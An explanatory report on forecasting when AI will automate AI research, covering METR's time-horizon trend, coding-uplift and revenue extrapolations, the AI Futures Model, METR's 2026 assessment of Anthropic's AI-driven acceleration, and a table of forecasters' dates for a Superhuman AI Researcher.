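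A reader with a background in physics objected that a system can be superhuman with a finite horizon, as chess programs are, so the trend could stay exponential far beyond human level and the AC requirement should be lower. The project accepted this view as reasonable, and users can choose settings that reflect it. There is little data to decide between the two views, but the January note reports that changing only the parameter that controls how the trend speeds up can move the forecast for the first AC from 2028 to 2050.

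### Why task length is getting harder to measure

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. These tasks can't distinguish well between models that complete nearly all of them. *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), METR also excludes models with horizons above 16 hours when it fits the trend, so the strongest models don't affect the slope.

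Inaccurate estimates of how long tasks take people affect the doubling time of METR's time horizons much less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at a four-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

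Doublings may also differ in how much progress they represent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that the time a task takes humans is a good overall predictor of its difficulty for AI, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 5 to 10 minutes may therefore be a larger or smaller step for a model than going from 5 to 10 hours.

METR published a new task suite in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They added open-ended tasks and tasks they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones, and the exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take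 a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Models did much worse at tasks that require judgment. In one, they designed new tests for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

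The contrast suggests that the original suite overstated general ability. A computer can check whether a program works, so companies can train models on millions of such problems, and evaluators can easily make tests from the same kind of problem. No computer can reliably check whether a research direction is promising, so evaluators need experts to grade each attempt, and companies have less to train on. Weak judgment is a serious obstacle for a Superhuman AI Researcher, though it may be only a modest one for an AC.

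Models' performance on real work supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and rejects the extrapolations, after comparing them with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. Extrapolating from capabilities-index scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on September 1, 2026, while Naam's figures imply about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Even when Naam compares the same models instead of the overall frontier, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times too long.

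If the gap stayed at 33-fold, a forecaster could correct for it by raising the AC requirement by the same factor, which adds five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. If the gap is widening, as Naam claims, the problem is bigger, because horizons for real work are doubling more slowly than horizons on the tests. The evidence for widening is OpenAI data covering only June to October. It also depends on converting index scores into horizons, and the internal figures would be too low if some of the real tasks were impossible. The comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do at work, but weaker evidence that the gap is widening.

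### Coding uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The main advantage of this measure is that forecasters disagree less about the value at which an AC arrives, though its main weakness is that nobody knows the current value well.

An uplift of 1x means that AI is no help at all, so the method tracks the amount above 1. If this amount doubles at a steady pace,

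months until AC = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where D is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift at which an AC arrives. Kokotajlo's median values in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an AC at 20x. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

The first row of the table below is Kokotajlo's case. Each of the others changes one input.

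| Change | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC at 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 4x today | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2x today | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |

The 32x in the third row is the median result of the full AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues expect the true value to be a little lower, because the model leaves out the possible use of AI on coding tasks that people do more efficiently. The date depends only weakly on which requirement is used. Raising the requirement by more than half delays the date by less than four months, whereas the whole wait grows in proportion to the doubling time.

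The other two variations use actual estimates of current uplift. Anthropic's employees estimated 4x on average in an internal survey in April 2026. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between the two, and also draws on a private estimate of 1.7x by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt's estimate covers all AI research work, so it is probably lower than the figure for coding alone.

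Kokotajlo's doubling time also starts from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x within seven months. The amount above 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model the latest answers were based on, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by treating the model as if it had come out on the date the trend predicted for that level of capability, which raises the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

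Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always report twice the true amount above 1, the doubling time is still correct, because the error is the same factor at the start and end of the period. The doubling time would be wrong if their overestimate had grown as the models improved. Even a constant overestimate makes the starting value too high, and halving the amount above 1 to correct for it delays the AC by one doubling time.

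### Revenue

Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift because companies and journalists report it regularly. The reasoning for using it is that customers pay for useful work, so an AI that can replace a company's coders should earn far more than today's AI does. Anthropic's annualized revenue (current revenue scaled to a full year) had been growing about tenfold a year and was above $10 billion by the April update. Claude Code, its coding tool, passed $2.5 billion nine months after release.

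Lifland and colleagues use AI capabilities to predict revenue instead of extending the revenue trend over time. The leading developer's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in August 2026 the index was rising by 15 points a year. Using capabilities lets the forecast account for changes in the pace of AI progress. It predicts slower revenue growth if data center construction slows and the index gains only 10 points a year, and faster growth if AI speeds up research.

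The forecasters then have to guess how much revenue the leading company would have when an AC arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 20 times today's revenue. The company would reach that level in about 16 months if its revenue grew tenfold a year. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow and use medians of five- to sevenfold a year, so it would take 18 to 22 months.

Revenue is the least direct of the three measures. It can rise because a company raises its margins or devotes more of its chips to serving customers, even if its models are no better at coding. It could also stay low when an AC arrives if the company keeps its best model for its own research. There is also no strong reason to expect revenue to keep growing by the same factor for each point on the index.

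Even so, the three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same AC date in August 2026. He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, but it is a fairly weak one, because one person chose the inputs to all three and they feed into the same model of AI progress. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation. They acknowledge that they could have been biased toward their existing views.

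### How the AI Futures Model works

The simple extrapolations assume that the doubling time stays the same until the AC arrives. The AI Futures Model estimates how the doubling time would change as AI takes over more of the research. It simulates the leading AI company in these steps:

1. The inputs are past and projected figures for the company's computing power and human research staff.
2. The model calculates the company's effective compute and converts it into a score on the capabilities index. Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the simulation started from a score of 161.
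3. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve that passes 100% at some finite level, since the forecasters think it unrealistic that people would stay better at some coding tasks forever. The model combines the work of people and AI agents into a total amount of coding labor, which also gives the uplift.
4. AI's research taste rises separately. Two settings matter most here: how fast taste improves with general capability, and how much better a company's top researcher is than its median one. Lifland's median for the second setting is a factor of 4.
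5. Coding labor and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from them. The result is a rate of software progress, after an allowance for ideas getting harder to find.
6. Better software raises effective compute, which increases automation and taste in the next round.

The third step uses the trends in task length, uplift and revenue to help set the level of effective compute at which coding is fully automated. For task length or revenue, the forecaster picks a value at the AC, and the model finds the effective compute at which the trend reaches it. For uplift, the forecaster enters today's value and its doubling time, which determine how steep the automation curve is. The effective compute needed for the AC follows from that curve. The full model therefore calculates uplift at the AC, whereas the simple calculation takes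 it as an input.

In the full model, uplift above 1 grows almost exponentially while the AC is far off. The doubling time shortens as the AC gets close, both because of the shape of the automation curve and because AI is by then speeding up overall progress. This is one reason the full model can give an earlier date than the simple calculation, even though it requires more uplift.

Lifland and colleagues changed the sixth step in August 2026. Until then, a new algorithm immediately improved the simulated company's AI, whereas a real company first has to train a model with it. The new version simulates the leading model's training run, so new algorithms improve the AI only as it is trained with them. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. It also lets researchers estimate the effect of a policy that reduces the computing power available for AI development.

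Another correction accounted for AI's contribution to current progress, which was already noticeable (METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests the same). An earlier version of the model had assumed that people produced this progress without AI, so it underestimated how fast effective compute had been growing and overestimated how productive each increase was. Combined with the faster growth that the model projects, these errors would have made the predicted date of the AC too early.

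A single run gives one date for each milestone. To produce a probability distribution, each forecaster gives a range for every uncertain setting, and the software runs the simulation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. One run might combine fast uplift growth with poor research taste. If the AC arrives before 2030 in 60% of the runs, the model's probability for that is 60%. The forecasters also assign weights to the three ways of fixing the AC level and combine the results using those weights.

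The random draws show how uncertainty about the settings affects the date, but not how an error in the model's structure would affect it, because every run shares that structure. The long neglect of training time was such an error, and varying the settings would not have revealed it.

### Adjusting the model's output

Each forecaster adjusts the model's distribution by hand to account for what the model leaves out, then publishes the result as an "all-things-considered" forecast.

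Kokotajlo made the smallest adjustment to the AC forecast in August 2026, narrowing the distribution slightly because the three methods agreed and moving it a month earlier after a comparison with *AI 2027*. Events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the AC in mid-2027. The adjusted median was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple uplift calculation gives.

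Lifland moved the AC date later, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. The model behind *AI 2027* had given a median of December 2028 for a somewhat stronger coding milestone, but Lifland chose 2030, and now thinks that looks closer to the truth. The adjustment was smaller this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Lifland also worried about the model's assumption that training data improve in proportion to algorithms, which might fail if AI-generated data prove unreliable.

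Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, found the model too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, and Halstead lowered these probabilities to 60% and 80%. Halstead also saw some reasons to expect an earlier date. For example, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But uplift could stall if AI gets better at narrow technical work without becoming correspondingly more trustworthy or better at judging what is true.

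Lifland and Halstead adjust takeoff separately. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. That effect could shorten a long takeoff, so Lifland speeds takeoff up. In each simulation, Halstead randomly caps takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped. Halstead also gives each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, in case real research has slow steps that the model does not include.

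## How much AI already speeds up AI research

A forecast that starts from coding uplift needs an estimate of how large that uplift is now. Until recently, outsiders could base this estimate only on surveys, small trials and companies' own statements. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined one leading company's internal data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between mid-August and late October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, together putting in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's own list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses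 of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

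METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though the companies it evaluates give it access and free tokens, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Bot Mutiny lists other complications that METR disclosed. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

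METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Most of the evidence it could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

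Other analysis choices change the 1.9x estimate to anywhere from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4x. METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9x an overestimate, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would be a reason to distrust the 1.4x.

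The data from public models alone could show steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Mowshowitz, that explanation fails once unreleased internal models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7x to 1.9x. This is good evidence that the acceleration is not just the result of one unusually strong release, but only a few people can check the internal models' scores.

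Progress on the index can accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index started growing 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and companies began to focus on reinforcement learning. Almost all of METR's baseline therefore falls in a period of fast growth. That makes another doubling of the growth rate more impressive, but the earlier acceleration is also a precedent for a large speedup from a new training method. A similar discovery in 2025 could have caused part of the new acceleration.

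Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers other explanations for Anthropic's jump: a fluke, catching up with competitors, more training compute, or better agentic skills. METR is confident that the jump did not come from faster growth in training compute, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as attributing that model's gains to human research rather than AI assistance.

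METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration that continues today, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9x figure is about 0.7, so AI alone would give an acceleration of about 1.7x. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that most of the current speedup comes from AI, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust, though they can check the 1.9x at least roughly.

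Anthropic's estimate had been close to METR's. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

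The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its November filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

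Many experts had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### Faster progress requires much faster researchers

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because their labor is only one input to progress.

A model by Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses, shows the size of the difference. It makes software progress proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power a company uses for research experiments rather than for training its main models. If everyone works 1.7 times as fast and research compute stays on its usual trend, software progress becomes 1.7^0.55, or about 1.34, times as fast. Software supplies roughly two thirds of overall progress in this model and training compute supplies the rest, so overall progress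 becomes only about 1.2 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software progress would have to be about twice as fast, which would require everyone to work about 3.7 times as fast.

The table shows the same calculation for several values of uplift. The last column shows the results if the company also has twice as much research compute as it would have had on its earlier trend.

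| Uplift | Overall progress with research compute on trend | Overall progress with research compute at twice trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1x | 1.0x | 1.2x |
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.4x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| 4x | 1.8x | 2.3x |
| 7x | 2.3x | 3.0x |

These figures apply to the start of an acceleration. As progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Companies used to offset this by hiring, but they are still hiring at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After a year of fast progress, an uplift of 7x gives about 1.6x the old pace of progress in Tadepalli's version of the calculation, compared with 2.3x in the table. Cotra also allows for this and guesses that doubling the pace of progress now takes an uplift of around 10x, though substantially more or less is plausible.

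METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) guesses that a much lower uplift, about 3.5x, is enough to double overall progress. So even if experts accept that AI has doubled the pace, they disagree by about a factor of three on how much researchers must have sped up.

### Did extra computing power cause part of it?

Tadepalli published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about the cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but he points out that it did not rule out faster growth in research compute. Doubling research compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by 1.24x without any help from AI.

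Tadepalli also thinks such an increase is extremely likely. When researchers become more productive, they think of more experiments worth running, so an extra chip becomes more valuable to them. If a company's researchers sped up dramatically and it didn't give them more chips, it would waste much of the gain.

Tadepalli (2026) estimates AI's own share of the acceleration in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. In Greenblatt's model, if each chip costs the same however many the company uses, its best response to a given uplift is to raise research compute by the same factor. Labor then contributes 55% of the combined effect and compute 45%. If the two together explain the 80% that METR credits to AI, AI's own share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

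The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is the price of chips. A company that wants more research compute has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and paying customers, and both get more expensive the more it takes. Suppose each doubling of research compute makes the next chip 2.5 times as costly. The best response to a 4x uplift is then to raise research compute by only about 1.5x, and labor's share of the combined effect rises from 55% to about 80%. Labor's share would also be about 80% if the best response were to raise research compute by the full 4x but Anthropic had made less than a third of that adjustment (on a logarithmic scale). Tadepalli's argument shows that research compute probably contributed, but he estimated how much by assuming Anthropic did what a sensible company would do, without data on what it did.

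The estimate also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers faster, one could credit AI with the whole effect, including the part from the added chips. But in a software-driven intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly constant, so the relevant measure is how much faster AI makes research with the same chips. That measure includes only the part of the effect that comes from labor, so METR's 1.7x may be too high for this purpose even if METR is right about how the acceleration came about.

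### A 12x uplift or a 1.3x uplift

The highest estimates of uplift come from informal Slack polls at Anthropic, in which staff picked an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. The reported uplift reached 12x in October 2026. Cotra notes that this fits well with the roughly 10x uplift that a doubling seems to require. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli argues that even 7x is implausible because of the trades it implies. In Greenblatt's model, if AI made every researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its research compute, or dismiss 98% of its researchers, than give up frontier AI. The second figure is so high because adding people helps less than speeding them up. Tadepalli's numbers imply that total research labor grows with about the square root of headcount, so a 7x speedup is worth as much as 49 times the staff. He suspects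 that most Anthropic researchers would reject both trades.

When OpenAI asked its researchers about trades of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, a team that keeps 60% of its people has about 77% as much labor (the square root of 0.6), so AI must provide an uplift of 1/0.77, or about 1.3x, to make up for the loss. The answer about computing power also gives about 1.3x. An uplift of that size would speed up overall progress by only 1.10x to 1.12x.

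The OpenAI survey is a poor measure of total uplift because it compares frontier AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so its estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed and is too low. The comparison is reasonable for gains since December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, which was near the start of the acceleration that METR measured. The respondents also work at a different company, and a hypothetical question about losing 40% of one's colleagues is not obviously easier to answer accurately than a question about speed.

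A 1.3x uplift would also leave much of METR's finding unexplained. Together with a doubling of research compute, it gives 1.4x in the table. To reach 1.9x, Anthropic would have needed almost five times its usual trend in research compute, or another source of progress, such as unusually good human ideas. But if the true acceleration is only 1.4x, as METR found when it included all developers, a small uplift and a doubling of research compute would be enough to explain it. So the dispute over uplift depends partly on which of METR's estimates is right. Tadepalli expects that the true uplift was a little higher than 1.3x.

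There are good reasons to discount the 12x figure. People may report their speedup on one task that suited AI. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a week without AI, a 5x speedup, but he does not believe AI speeds up all his work that much. He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since few people would describe themselves as 1,100% more productive, which is equivalent to 12x.

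Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at tasks that used to fill 80% of the week and doesn't help with the rest. Work that used to take a week now takes 0.2 + 0.8/12, or about 0.27, of a week. The overall speedup is 3.75x, even though the researcher could truthfully report 12x for most tasks.

Task speedups can also overstate how much value AI adds. AI changes which tasks people choose, so METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much more value they create with it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes instead of taking far longer by hand. If the dashboard isn't important to the project, the researcher wouldn't have spent most of that extra time on it without AI.

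METR (2026) had already criticized a more formal survey of Anthropic's staff in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It said the results provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Previous METR research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The April survey, with an average of 4x, drew similar complaints. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the question's wording and how long people had spent answering it.

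Controlled trials don't rely on self-reports, but they have become difficult to run. A METR trial with data from February to June 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its problems. Developers were reluctant to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took. The small speedups the trial found are therefore weak evidence of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff in late 2026.

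Kwa bases his estimate on output instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean 8 times as much research. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone gave an uplift of more than 2x. His calculation assumes that code is no wordier than it was before 2025 and that each line is worth as much, which is doubtful when AI writes it. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

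An uplift of 2x to 4x fits more of this evidence than either extreme. Overall progress would speed up by about 1.7x with an uplift of 2x and research compute at twice its trend, or with an uplift of 4x and compute on trend. The required uplift would be higher after allowing for the easy ideas that Anthropic has already used up. Nobody outside the company can currently narrow the estimate much further.

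Tadepalli also takes Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence against a large effect. DeepMind's research automation results look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic, yet its Gemini 4 models have nearly caught up with its competitors'. If AI uplift largely determined the pace of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is fairly weak evidence, because DeepMind could have caught up by using more chips and the comparison covers only public models. Tadepalli concedes that a gap between the internal models probably remains.

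### What share of the research AI does

Companies have also started to publish how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of its research that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company also describes this as work that Claude "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

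The growth is remarkable, but AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress. If AI entirely took over 26% of a fixed amount of work, people could do the rest in 74% of the original time, an uplift of only 1.35x. A larger uplift would have to come mostly from AI helping with the work that people still lead, or from AI-led projects being more numerous or more valuable than the work they replaced. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research also accounted for only about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in mid-July.

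OpenAI instead reports how much labor its AI agents add, which is the equivalent of more than three days of research for each day of human research at the company (Fortune, 2026). If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have more than four times its human research labor. But agents working in parallel are more like extra staff than faster staff. If the value of labor grows with the square root of headcount, as in Tadepalli's calculation, quadrupling the workforce gives an uplift of about 2x.

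According to Bot Mutiny, AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers reported "signs of life" that it soon could. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

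## What forecasters expect and why they disagree

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast on November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

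METR's report was the main reason for the change. The forecasters derive a 1.7x acceleration from the report, a level the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't reach until five months later. They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

### The methods behind the 2027 date

The group compared several simple extrapolations with a filtered version of the AI Futures Model.

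| Method | What it assumes or extends | SAR arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulated histories with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste | Progress continues at its recent pace and gets no faster | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
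| Davidson's toy model | A software-driven intelligence explosion happens | Sometime in 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Labor uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The research taste method calculates when AI would be as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as a company's best researcher. It doesn't depend on a feedback loop, and it gives 2027 as the date for a SAR even if progress only continues at its recent pace.

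The method based on uplift per index point starts from the observation that a gain in capabilities now speeds up research more than the same gain used to. For example, if a point on the index multiplied uplift by 1.05 a year ago and multiplies it by 1.10 now, the method assumes it will multiply uplift by 1.15 a year from now. This gives a date of December 2027 if Anthropic's staff have reported their uplift accurately. If AI did almost nothing for research a year ago, the rise since then has been steeper, and the date moves up to July.

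Labor uplift gives the latest date. That date could be too late, because uplift may grow faster than exponentially as AI gets close to doing all the work, or too early, because the employees' reports of uplift are probably too high.

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them use data from Anthropic, so an error in METR's estimate or in the staff surveys would shift several of the forecast dates at once. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software-driven explosion happens, which many skeptics doubt.

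### How the filtered model works

Filtering leaves the ranges of the AI Futures Model's settings unchanged but discards every simulated history that doesn't match the measured acceleration. Suppose that in 300 of 10,000 histories, AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. Only those 300 remain, and the new median is the date by which half of them have produced a SAR.

Unlike the simple extrapolations, the filtered model includes the further acceleration from more automation. It also starts from more capable AI. In the median surviving history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. It is unclear whether real AI had reached that level, because P-Zero's and METR's tests of research judgment support opposite conclusions.

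Lifland and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, keeping only histories that also had an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026. This gives later dates, because most histories that pass the first filter were below 1.2x in May and rose very steeply afterward. Even on this slower path, the part of the acceleration above 1x grows from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months.

Before METR's report, Kokotajlo's version of the model put the probability of an acceleration of at least 1.7x in November 2026 below 4%, and the other forecasters' versions put it lower still. The surprise could mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement is too high. The filter takes the 1.7x as given, which effectively rules out the second explanation.

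A forecaster who allowed for errors in both the model and METR's evidence would put the probability that the true acceleration is at least 1.7x somewhere between 4% and 100%. Suppose METR's evidence is ten times as likely if the acceleration is at least 1.7x as it is if the acceleration is lower. Someone who started at the model's 4% should then move to about 29%. But there is also reason to doubt the 4%. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the model, explains that it dated full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because it assumed smaller speedups before that point. METR's figure suggests that this change was a mistake. Someone who distrusted the assumption and started at 15% would end up at about 64%.

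The filter can also select only from histories that the old settings allow. A large acceleration could mean that AI is closer to a SAR than the forecasters thought, or that AI speeds up research a lot while still being far from a SAR, which would make the early date less likely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had already moved toward both views earlier in 2026, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's error but reached no strong conclusion. Until they find it, the February 2027 date is better evidence of how much the forecast depends on METR's number than of when a SAR will arrive.

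### Where other forecasters stand

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a forecast as a private citizen in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the question with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, explained his own view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The table also includes two forecasts from before METR's report, one from Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research) and one from Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

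| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated in 2027 | Slightly more likely than not |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | More than 50% |
| Mowshowitz | SAR in 2027 | Below 50%, but not far below |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, so by November 2027 | About 1 in 3 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
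| Tadepalli | Superintelligence in 2027 | Not likely |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Greenblatt, late 2025 | "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | About 6% |
| Naam, September 2026 | Self-improvement that sustains itself | The feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak |

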